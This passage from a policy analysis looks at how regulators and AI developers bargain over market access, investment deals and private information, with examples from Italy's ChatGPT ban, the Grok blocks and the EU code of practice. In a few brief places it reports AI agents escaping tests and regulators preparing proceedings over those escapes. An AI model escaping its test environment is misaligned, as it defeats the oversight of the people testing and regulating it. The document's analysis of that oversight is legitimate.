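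Christoph expects the first cases to shape how seriously developers take later ones. He cites the Commission's early proceedings against X, TikTok and others under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. None of those cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using it. The AI Office has fewer staff than the team that enforced that law, so it may struggle to do the same.

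The Act's reach is also unclear. Some lawyers say that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. If courts accept such readings, withholding a model from European customers might not exempt its developer from the rules.

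### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy used a threat of exclusion three years before the Commission had these powers. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It could act alone under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would "of course defer" and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy (The Decoder, 2023).

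The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a notice of 12 April, set conditions for the service's return. OpenAI had until 30 April to explain its use of data, give users and non-users ways to exercise their rights, and establish a legal basis for training on personal data. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

OpenAI had added an online form that people could use to object to the use of their data, and a fuller privacy policy that they could read before signing up. It had also published an explanation of the personal data it used for training, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes as addressed to non-users too. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe. According to the Garante's statement in ANSA (2023), OpenAI in some cases also made the new information available to users outside Europe.

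These concessions required little of OpenAI, which changed web pages, forms and policies but did not have to retrain its models. The harder question of whether the original training had been lawful remained unresolved, and the Garante continued its investigation alongside a task force of European data protection authorities.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the block's effect on Italians in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. A sudden block can therefore disrupt work, but the recovery suggests that many people soon found a way round it. Both effects make exclusion a weaker long-term threat than the first days of a block suggest.

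The Garante's later fine was less successful than the block. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the fine on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

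PPC Land reports that the court ruled that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, without clearing the company of breaking the law. According to a summary credited to Rijo in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the Garante lost its jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment takes the lead. If the summary is right, OpenAI ended Italy's power to fine it by opening an office in another country. The emergency block had already worked in four weeks, before OpenAI could have made such a move.

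### The blocks and investigations over Grok

The second case concerns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and its chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

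Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so a day later. Both demanded effective safeguards before they would restore access. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, a court order blocking the service. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

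X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which did not satisfy the regulators. On 14 January it said it had stopped all users from using Grok's account on X to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and that it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X gave it written commitments. But Reuters reported in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images in some of its tests, even when reporters told it that the people shown had not consented.

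The governments' threats were credible because the harm was severe and fell on their own residents, and people who lost Grok could use another chatbot. The regulators did not need to agree on a common position before acting, so the first blocks came within about two weeks of the images spreading. It is harder to say which regulator persuaded xAI to make its main concession, which came four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its case, while public anger was growing everywhere. A joint body might have insisted on testing the new safeguards before any member restored access, but it would probably have taken longer to act.

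### When developers threaten to leave

A developer gains from leaving a market if complying would cost it more than the market is worth. Its threat to leave, like a regulator's threat to exclude it, is doubtful if the one making the threat would be worse off carrying it out than giving way.

Sam Altman made the best-known threat to withdraw from a market on 24 May 2023, while the European Parliament was debating how the AI Act should treat models like OpenAI's. He said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, then the responsible EU commissioner, accused the company of blackmail. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

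The remark could have been a bluff, an honest warning about a draft that OpenAI thought it could not follow, or an attempt to get the draft changed. One of OpenAI's concerns was that the Act would treat every general-purpose model as high-risk. The final Act did not, but many companies and governments had lobbied on the same point. OpenAI's quick retreat suggests that leaving would have been worse for the company than complying with the rules it expected.

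Later events offer better evidence because companies actually withheld products.

| Product | Reason the company or regulator gave | What happened next | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | The Irish data protection authority had not received enough information | It reached the EU in July, about four months after its first release, with extra privacy controls | Compliance delay |
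| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024 | Apple said that EU competition rules could endanger users' privacy and security | It reached EU iPhones in spring 2025, with the law still in force | Compliance delay mixed with bargaining |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images, 2024 | Meta cited unpredictable European regulation | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded EU companies | Withdrawal at little cost to Meta, also useful for bargaining |

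A company that is bluffing should back down when the regulator stands firm. A compliance delay should end when the company finishes the necessary work, even if the law stays the same, while a company that is bargaining will try to hold out until the law changes. Compliance delays and bargaining are hard to tell apart because a company can take longer over the work than it needs to, and only the company knows how long it needs.

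The Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to make some of their features work with rivals' products, covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. European Mac users could get Apple Intelligence in English in October 2024, months before European iPhone users. Language and technical readiness therefore cannot explain the whole delay, and the law probably mattered. Apple also used such delays to argue for the Act's repeal, pointing in September 2025 to features that Europeans were missing. But it had already released Apple Intelligence in the EU without winning repeal.

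Meta could withhold Llama more easily, because it gave the model away and earned little directly from European licences. It kept selling advertisements to Europeans. Its licence also let people in the EU use finished products built on the model, so the restriction mostly affected European firms that wanted to build with it. Withholding a model loses less revenue than leaving the EU and is a more believable threat. A developer can similarly keep selling its older models in Europe while holding back the newest.

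### Meta's news blocks in Australia and Canada

Two laws that made online platforms pay for news show what can happen when a company carries out its threat. The laws aren't about AI, but they allow a rare comparison because the same company faced similar demands from two governments within three years.

Australia's law allowed the government to designate a platform, which then had to negotiate with news publishers. If they failed to agree, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. Google threatened in January 2021 to withdraw its search engine, and Microsoft promptly offered to expand its own. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. Facebook, now Meta, removed news from its Australian service on 18 February, also blocking pages of health departments, emergency services and charities.

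Five days later, the government and Facebook reached a compromise. Ministers agreed to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before designating it, and to give it a month's notice. Facebook restored news and signed deals, and the government never designated either company. Rod Sims, who led the Australian competition authority at the time, has estimated the resulting payments at more than A$200 million a year. But Meta was free to let its deals expire, and in March 2024 it announced that it would not renew them.

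Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, applied to any platform that met its criteria, so the government could not promise to leave Meta alone in return for a few private deals. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada on 1 August and had not restored it two years later. Google also threatened to remove news but settled in November for C$100 million a year, below the C$172 million the government had estimated Google would owe.

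Canadian publishers suffered much of the harm from Meta's decision. The law was based on an overestimate of how much Meta needed news. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found in *Old News, New Reality* (2024) that after a year, publishers' engagement on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by about 85%, while Canadians' use of Facebook had hardly changed.

Australia's more flexible law probably explains part of the difference, because it gave both sides a way to retreat. Meta also had more reason to hold out in 2023, since other legislatures were considering similar laws. Suppose that news in one country is worth 10 to a platform and the law would cost it 3. That is worth paying if no other country follows. But if three equal markets would then demand the same, conceding would cost 12 across all four, and the platform would do better to give up the 10 if doing so deterred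 the others. A company can therefore resist a regulator acting alone more than that regulator's market would justify, because it is also bargaining with the regulators that come later.

The Canadian case also shows why a company may prefer to withdraw a feature rather than leave a country. Meta dropped news, which the law would have made it pay for, and kept its Canadian advertising business. Google had less room to do the same, because omitting news would have made its search engine worse. An AI developer is closer to Meta's position when it can remove the regulated feature with little loss. If the rule covers the model behind all its products, the developer is closer to Google's position.

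### When one market's rule spreads

Regulators gain most from a large market when companies apply its rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). It requires a large market, a regulator with the capacity and will to set strict rules, and a rule about something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers. Companies must also be unable to make separate product versions cheaply for different places. They then follow the strictest important rule worldwide, although no other government has asked them to.

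Suppose an EU safeguard would cost a developer 3 in Europe and another 6 if it applied the safeguard everywhere else. Keeping a separate European version would cost an additional F. If F is 8, a single worldwide version is cheaper, so the developer applies the safeguard everywhere. If F is 2, a separate version is cheaper, and the developer applies the safeguard only in Europe.

In the same example, following the EU's rule costs the developer 9 in total when separate versions are expensive. If the European market is worth only 8, the developer would rather leave. When F is 2, compliance costs 5 and the developer stays. Geoblocking, which means changing or refusing a service according to the user's location, therefore makes Europe's rules less likely to spread but more likely to be followed in Europe.

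In 2018, Facebook showed how cheaply a company can treat users in different markets separately. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, it moved about 1.5 billion non-European users from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, so the law would not cover them. OpenAI's 2023 changes to ChatGPT spread more widely because it could show everyone the same privacy information at almost no extra cost. X combined both approaches in its response over Grok, applying one restriction to all users and another only where the images were illegal.

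Whether a developer makes a separate version of an AI model for one market depends largely on where in development a rule applies. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) pointed out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that separate versions are more expensive if the company has to split its product early. A rule about training data may require a second training run, and developers are unlikely to train two frontier models to satisfy one market. Filters, age checks and refusals of certain requests come much later, and a developer can vary them by country. When a developer tests a model for Europe before release, other regulators can also benefit from the results, but only if they can see them.

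### Leverage through business customers

Countries with smaller markets than the EU's might still have leverage through the companies that use AI within their borders. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish developer states, where companies build the most advanced models, from deployer states, where businesses adapt and use them. A hospital or bank that builds a service on an American model has staff and property in its own country, so a local authority can enforce rules against it without help from abroad.

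They also expect these businesses to be easier to regulate than the developers. There are many of them, so no small group can dominate the negotiations or hire most of the available experts. Firms that follow the rules want the authorities to catch competitors that don't. Businesses also want developers to be regulated, because they want safer products and would like to share liability when something goes wrong. A developer may then face the same demand from its customers as from a regulator.

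Restricting what customers may buy works best when the developer needs those customers. Suppose a country requires its banks to buy only models that an outside laboratory has tested. If one developer has its model tested and its rival doesn't, the first will win the banks' business. If neither does, the banks go without, and the country has harmed its own companies in the hope that the developers will give way first. This amounts to a threat of exclusion and raises the same question of whether the public can bear it.

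Meta's Llama licence is a difficult case for the argument. It excluded the European companies that would have deployed the model, but let European consumers use products that companies elsewhere had built with it. Meta did not change the licence to keep the European deployers. Deployers should have more influence when the developer sells a paid service, because each lost customer reduces its revenue. They have less when access to a model is restricted, because the developer can easily replace them.

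Developers are also becoming deployers by selling finished assistants and agents directly to the public, with no local business between them and the regulator. Christoph wrote in May that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI Act, would give the AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also built the underlying model. A national authority would then have less power under the Act to influence OpenAI by regulating ChatGPT as a product.

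Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that regulating deployers cannot remove every risk. A hospital can check how staff use a model's answers, but it cannot tell whether the model would help someone attack another hospital. Hacker and colleagues also think only a handful of states can enforce their rules against foreign developers, and recommend that the others form coalitions to shape international technical standards. National standards bodies usually have one vote each on these standards, so small countries have more influence over them than in bargaining that depends on market size. The EU's AI Act turns some of these standards into leverage, because it presumes that a company following the recognised ones complies with the law. Setting standards takes time, and standards bodies cannot make a developer provide a model it has decided to withhold.

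## Separate deals with individual governments over compute, investment and early access

A developer can seek lighter terms without making threats by offering a government something attractive, such as a data centre or early access to a model, while other governments are still deciding what to demand. Economists call this tactic divide and conquer. It can leave regulators worse off as a group even though each signs willingly.

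### How an offer to one regulator weakens another

Suppose two regulators must each decide whether to insist on strict terms. If both insist, the developer accepts and each regulator gains 6. A regulator that signs weak terms gains 2, whatever the other does. A regulator that insists alone gains 0, because the developer won't build strict safeguards for a single market and serves only the other. Weak terms in both markets would save the developer 8.

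The developer first offers one regulator a bonus worth 5 for signing. With the bonus, signing brings that regulator 7, which is more than the 6 it could get by holding out, so it signs. The second regulator has lost its partner and would get 0 by holding out and 2 by signing, so it signs without a bonus. The developer gains 3 overall, because it saves 8 and gives up 5 in the bonus.

| | If both regulators hold out | After the offer | Change |
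|---|---|---|---|
| First regulator | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Second regulator | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Developer | 0 | 3 | +3 |

With these numbers, the offer only moves value from the second regulator to the other two parties, but such an offer can also reduce the total. If weak terms saved the developer 6 instead of 8, the developer would still gain 1 after paying the bonus, while the three parties together would have 10 instead of 12.

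Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied a general form of this problem, in which one party makes offers to any number of others, whose decisions affect each other's welfare. That party's profit is the total surplus minus what the others could get by refusing, so it gains by making refusal less attractive. In one example, a monopolist pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. The rival needs enough customers to cover its costs, so each customer who signs makes the rival less likely to enter and hurts those who have not signed. Segal finds that when the offers are public and signing hurts those who refuse, more people sign than is best for the whole group.

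The tactic works in the regulators' case because the developer makes its offers one at a time and the regulator that holds out cannot block the deal. If the second regulator could veto weak terms for both, the developer would have to compensate each of them for settling for 2 instead of 6. The compensation would total at least 8 and use up everything the developer saved. A regulator has something close to a veto if the developer sells one version worldwide and needs that regulator's market.

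Simultaneous offers can have a similar effect. Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, analyse a defendant who makes offers to several plaintiffs at once when going to court has fixed costs. The plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. They do worse still when the offers come one after another or there are more plaintiffs.

### Doubt, secrecy and equal treatment

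The bonus of 5 assumes the first regulator is certain that the second would also hold out. If it puts the chance at one in two, holding out is worth 3 on average, and any bonus above 1 is enough. If it puts the chance below one in three, it will sign without a bonus.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) describes how an outsider who would lose from the cooperation can prevent it by paying bribes, imposing penalties or sabotaging communication. A developer that already planned to build a data centre worth 5 to the first regulator's country could impose a penalty by threatening to cancel it. Holding out would then bring the regulator at most 1. If the regulator believed the threat, it would sign, and the developer would keep all 8.

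Posner and colleagues also consider the repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting even if it fully trusts the other, and only the prospect of future dealings keeps them cooperating. Governments are closer to this situation when a developer plans a single large data centre and signals that the country with the lightest rules will get it. Better communication between the governments would not be enough, because each would still want the data centre.

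*Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone can observe them, but not when the offers are secret and a party that receives an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about what the others received. In the example above, if the first regulator believes that the second will sign anyway, it expects 0 from holding out, so the developer has no reason to pay it a bonus. Secrecy therefore removes the bonus but doesn't necessarily preserve the strict terms, because two regulators that expect each other to sign will both accept weak terms without a bonus. When a government signs publicly, on the other hand, every other government learns that it may soon be holding out alone.

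A rule of equal treatment would make the tactic more expensive. If the developer had to offer both regulators the same bonus, it would pay 10 to save 8. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examines such a rule and finds that its effects depend on how eager each party is to sign. In the example, the rule would not help regulators that already distrusted each other enough to sign without a bonus. Che and Spier suggest that plaintiffs agree to refuse discriminatory offers, vote on settlements or pay each other to hold out. The second regulator could likewise pay the first to hold out. It loses 4 when the first signs, while the first gains only 1, so a payment of 2 would leave both better off than if they signed. The developer could respond by raising its bonus, but that would soon use up most of the 8 it saves.

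When there are many regulators, each is more likely to think its own refusal would change nothing. Segal's 1999 paper shows that as the number of parties grows, small ones can come to act as if their own choices didn't change the total, at least when each has only a slight effect on the outcome. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, finds that the best scheme for winning the parties over ranks them by a weight that roughly reflects how much they have at stake, and starts with the lowest. A developer following this advice would begin with governments that are easy to satisfy and use their signatures to put pressure on the rest. A small country's signature may put little pressure on the European Commission, though, since the Commission can demand strict terms for access to a large market without that country's help.

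### Sharing the gains from lighter rules

In the example, the developer pays the bonus from what it saves through weaker terms. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a similar exchange between companies and their host countries, as part of a model of how governments and technology companies respond to each other.

The model has three steps. A government first decides whether to regulate an activity on its territory. The company then complies, leaves the market or evades the rule by moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving customers in the first country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules to the company's activity abroad.

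Google Books is one of their examples of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then offered the service to Europeans too. Scanning them in Europe could have made it liable there. This kind of evasion is relatively easy for digital products but much harder for a company with large physical assets in the country, because the authorities can seize them.

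So far the company only takes advantage of differences between countries that already exist. In the second part of the model, it can also create them by sharing its gains with a host country. Suppose a rule costs a developer 8 and moving the regulated work abroad would cost 3, so moving saves it 5. It could give the host country 2 of that in jobs and taxes and keep 3. If lighter rules harm the host's own residents by only 1, because most users live elsewhere, the host gains 1 overall and has a reason to keep its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues call this a form of regulatory capture.

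Their main example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and then had growing reasons to please them, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with their own incentives. In a shorter article on the model, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold go too far when they argue that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and prevented it from enforcing the GDPR. The regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. But its European counterparts have had to push it. In 2021 they made it raise a planned fine for WhatsApp from at most €50 million to €225 million. So Ireland is better evidence that a host country enforces rules slowly and leniently than that it doesn't enforce them at all.

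Extending a rule abroad removes the gain that the company and its host government would have shared. The EU has tried to do this in the AI Act. The Act's preamble says developers must respect European copyright for any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. If courts uphold that reading, a developer could not repeat what Google did with its scanners. It could still avoid the duty by staying out of the EU market, which is the exit option in the bargaining model.

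Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to be fragmented, with occasional cooperation, because no large power will let another write its rules. They add that conflicting rules are expensive for companies that depend on scale, so companies may come to support common ones. Developers benefit less from divided regulators when they have to build a different product for each.

### What developers offer governments

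Data centres are the most visible benefit that developers offer governments in these deals. In May 2025, OpenAI started a programme called OpenAI for Countries, offering to help governments build computing capacity at home, adapt ChatGPT for public services and fund local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project, including in the United States. In a document on the programme's approach to security, OpenAI lists keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America and building an international coalition around American AI among its aims. It says that working closely with the US government best serves these aims. A country that joins is therefore dealing with a company that aims to keep its best infrastructure in the United States and needs Washington's permission to export the chips.

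Three agreements from 2025 give an idea of what the two sides exchange.

| Agreement | From the developer | From the government or its companies | Legal force | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February | Help with using its models in public services | Cooperation in finding uses for them | Not binding | Continued work with the British testing institute |
| Stargate UAE, May | ChatGPT across the country and help running a one-gigawatt computing cluster | G42, an Emirati company, builds the cluster; the UAE also invests in American data centres | Contracts between companies, unpublished | None in the announcement |
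| UK and OpenAI, July | Possible investment in data centres, and more sharing of technical information | Cooperation in finding uses for its models in public services | Not binding | Information sharing that "may" expand |

The third agreement is the best documented. Sam Altman and Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, signed it on 21 July, and OpenAI (2025) presented it as a way to speed up AI adoption and help carry out the government's AI plan. According to the short safety section of the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, the government and OpenAI will work together to understand and reduce security risks. This may include a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute, safety research and joint work on safeguards. The memorandum does not specify when OpenAI must hand over a model, what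 happens if a test goes badly or whether a release could be delayed. Under its own terms, it is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves future purchasing decisions open.

OpenAI was already giving the institute its frontier models for safety evaluations, as TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China* notes. The memorandum therefore neither created this access nor made it more secure. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* criticises the agreement's lack of detail and places it in a series of British deals with Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic. These deals could also help Britain, because a government with several suppliers loses less when it falls out with one of them.

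Giving a government early access to a model takes some of the developer's engineers' time, whereas a data centre costs billions. Early access is worth most to a government when other governments don't have it. It also makes the government a better regulator, because an institute that examines a model before release learns what the model can do and which safeguards fail, and can use that knowledge in its next negotiation. A developer that offers early access to win goodwill may therefore face harder questions from the same authority later. Investing in data centres doesn't carry this risk, and the investment goes to a part of the government that has no interest in asking such questions.

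### Whether the deals softened regulation

There is no public evidence that a government weakened its rules for frontier models in return for one of these agreements. Britain is the most plausible case, because the Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and no such law followed. But ministers had already postponed the bill when they signed with OpenAI, and press reports in February 2025 attributed the delay to their wish to stay close to the Trump administration. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the government that month, so the timing fits a government that was already turning towards growth and wanted both lighter rules and American investment.

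Copyright policy offers some evidence to the contrary. The British government had favoured an exception that would let developers train models on protected works unless the owners objected, and OpenAI had argued for an even broader one. In March 2026, eight months after the memorandum, the government said it no longer preferred that option, which musicians, writers and publishers had campaigned against. If the memorandum gave OpenAI any influence over copyright, it was not enough to overcome their opposition.

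Companies also influence rules in other ways. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025, and found 249 instances that fit patterns of corporate capture. The most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws. Because the sample is limited to articles about four events, it can show which methods journalists and other writers noticed, but not how often companies use them or whether they worked.

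Lancieri and colleagues mention a case closer to an exchange of investment for influence, involving Mistral in the EU. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. Mistral, which had just become France's best hope in AI, lobbied for the same position. The final Act kept the rules but exempted open models from some of them. In this case France was defending a domestic company, without any new agreement. A foreign developer that builds a large data centre and employs thousands of people might hope for the same treatment eventually. This kind of influence would be hard to detect, because it would keep laws from being proposed.

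### Grid connections and sites as leverage

Developers also need governments' cooperation to build data centres. They were still competing for electricity and sites in 2026, although Lancieri and colleagues had expected good data to replace computing capacity as the main bottleneck in AI. A data centre for frontier models can use as much power as a large city. It needs land, permits and a grid connection, and a local authority can often refuse or delay any of these.

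How much an authority gains from this depends on where else the developer could build. Suppose a site would earn a developer 2 a month, and a state can delay its grid connection for ten months, costing the developer 20. If the developer could move the project to a neighbouring state for 4, it won't concede more than 4 to avoid the delay. States therefore have little bargaining power when many of them want the project, but much more when electricity is short everywhere, because moving becomes expensive or impossible. An electricity shortage can therefore help hosts that negotiate separately, even though a chip shortage weakens regulators that negotiate separately over a finished model.

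Texas, one of the most popular places to build data centres, paused their grid connections in August 2026. The state already had a law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, that set conditions for new users of 75 megawatts or more, though these concern only electricity and not the AI models it powers. The users must pay for studies of their effect on the grid and disclose whether they have applied for the same connection elsewhere in the state, and the grid operator can cut their supply in an emergency. The disclosure rule is meant to help the operator tell which requests are real, because data-centre developers apply for several sites and keep only the best.

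In Ireland, data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. From about 2022, the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025, the energy regulator replaced the freeze with a policy that requires new data centres to have their own generation or storage to match their demand, and to meet most of their annual use from renewable sources. Ireland has been strict on electricity with the same industry that it regulated lightly on privacy, probably because a power cut in Dublin harms Irish voters, while most of the people affected by lenient privacy enforcement lived in other countries. If so, local authorities will use their powers over sites to protect the local grid, water and air much more readily than to reduce a risk that the whole world shares.

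No authority appears to have used a grid connection or a building permit to obtain safety terms for a model. The closest attempt was President Biden's January 2025 order to lease federal land for AI data centres, which would have required companies using the sites to assess the national security risks of the models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone had built under it. His own order on data centres sought to speed up permits and dropped the risk assessment requirement.

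Others have not tried for practical reasons. A permit authority can usually consider only what its statute mentions. In 2025, xAI needed the county health department's permission for gas turbines at its Memphis data centre. The department could limit emissions but had no authority over the chatbot that the turbines would power. Also, the company applying for a connection is often a cloud provider that rents out the capacity and may not know which models its customers will train.

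Timing favours such conditions, however. A developer chooses a site years before it has the models that will run there, when it can still invest elsewhere and the host can still refuse. Once the building is up, the developer cannot move it, but the host will also be reluctant to lose the jobs and tax revenue. An authority that wanted safety terms would do best to ask for them before construction and make them cover future models. For example, it could require the operator to rent capacity only to developers that allow outside tests. A national government could do this more easily than a county, because it can change the statute and negotiate over permits and tests together.

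### Signing the EU's code one company at a time

The European Commission has made its own offers to win over developers separately. On 10 July 2025 it published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models only, safety. Signing brings legal certainty, and the Commission also promised to treat signatories still implementing the code during the first year as acting in good faith, and to take signatories' commitments into account when setting fines.

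Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said other parts, especially the copyright chapter, were harmful to innovation.

By letting xAI sign only the safety chapter of the code, the Commission got a commitment from a company that might otherwise have signed nothing. Suppose the safety chapter costs a developer €1 million and gives it legal certainty worth €2 million, while the other two chapters together cost €5 million and are worth €2 million. If the developer has to accept all three, it refuses, because it would pay €6 million for a benefit worth €4 million. If it can choose, it signs only the safety chapter. But other companies may then ask to choose too, including some that would have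 signed the whole code. None of the large signatories did so in 2025, perhaps because they had already announced their decisions or because they valued a full signature more than xAI did.

The Act still applies to both companies despite their refusals. Meta has to show by other means that it meets all its duties, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. It could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so the refusals carried little risk for the first year. Neither company has since received a public penalty under the Act for its models. The EU's proceedings over Grok fall under the Digital Services Act, which applies regardless of what xAI signed.

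OpenAI and Anthropic signed the full code, yet the Commission was reportedly preparing proceedings against them over their agents' escapes. Signing therefore seems to offer little protection after a serious incident. If Meta and xAI continue to avoid penalties, developers will have less reason to sign the next version, and the Commission will have to increase the benefits of signing or the consequences of refusing.

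## What developers know and regulators do not

Regulators bargain with developers that know far more than they do about the models under discussion. Developers have four main kinds of private information.

- Capabilities. A developer can study a model for months, including versions without safeguards, before anyone outside the company sees it.
- Internal use. Developers run their own models to write code and do research, often with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems than a customer would get.
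- Incidents. When a model misbehaves in a test, the evidence sits in the developer's logs.
- The cost of a safeguard, in delay, computing power and lost business.

### What ignorance costs a regulator

Suppose that entering a market is worth 10 to a developer, and that the regulator makes a single demand, which the developer can accept or refuse. Each unit of strictness costs the developer either 1 or 2. The developer knows which, but the regulator knows only that the low cost has a probability of 0.4. A low-cost developer would accept up to 10 units of strictness and a high-cost developer up to 5.

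If the regulator demands 5, the developer accepts in either case. If it demands 10, only a low-cost developer accepts, so the regulator gets 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. The regulator therefore demands 5. A low-cost developer then gives up 5 for a market worth 10 and keeps the other 5 as its information rent.

A regulator that knew the cost would demand 10 from a low-cost developer and 5 from a high-cost one, and would get 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average. A test that revealed the cost would therefore be worth 2 to the regulator. The test would be worth most, 2.5, if both costs were equally likely. If a low cost is more likely than a high one, a regulator without the test does better by demanding 10, but a high-cost developer may then stay away and the country would lose the model.

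Suppose two regulators face the same developer in markets of this kind, and the test costs 3. Neither will buy it alone, because each gains only 2 from it. If they split the cost, each would end up 0.5 better off. The problem remains even if the test is cheaper. At a price of 1.5, either regulator would gain 0.5 by buying the test, but it would gain 2 if the other bought it and shared the result. Each therefore has a reason to wait, and if both wait, neither learns anything.

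*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (David Baron and Roger Myerson, 1982) analyzes the general problem of a regulator that sets a company's price and subsidy without knowing its costs. Under the best policy, a low-cost company keeps some extra profit, because otherwise it would pretend to have high costs. The regulator limits that profit by giving high-cost companies worse terms than it would if it knew their costs, so they produce less.

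An AI regulator could try the same thing by letting a developer choose between accepting 7.5 units of strictness to enter the whole market and accepting 2.5 units to enter half of it, perhaps through a delayed launch. A low-cost developer gains 2.5 either way, so we can assume it takes the stricter terms. A high-cost developer can accept only the lighter ones. In this example, the choice reduces the information rent from 5 to 2.5, but the regulator also does worse. It gets 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 4.5 on average, less than the 5 it got from a single demand.

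Eric Bond and Thomas Gresik, in *Regulation of Multinational Firms with Two Active Governments* (1996), found that when two governments regulate the same company, each tries to capture the company's information rent and ignores the cost to the other, so together they can restrict its trade more than a joint authority would. Giacomo Calzolari's *Incentive Regulation of Multinational Enterprises* (2004) finds that the effect of separate regulation depends on how the company's activities in the two countries are related. If activity in one country can replace activity in the other, strictness in one pushes activity into the other, and the company tends to keep more of its rent. It keeps less if the activities reinforce each other, because the restrictions then add up. In the earlier examples, scarce chips are the first case and a shared launch cost is the second. Divided regulation may therefore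 help a developer with scarce chips in two ways, by weakening the regulators' threats and by letting the developer keep more of the rent it earns from what they don't know.

A regulator can sometimes get compliant developers to enter a market and non-compliant ones to stay out, without learning what they know. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator that sees only a sample of a model's results. The regulator charges an entry fee and grants licences whose value depends on those results, so a provider that expects to fail would lose money by entering. They prove that such a scheme can admit every compliant provider and keep out every non-compliant one only if no mixture of failing models would pass.

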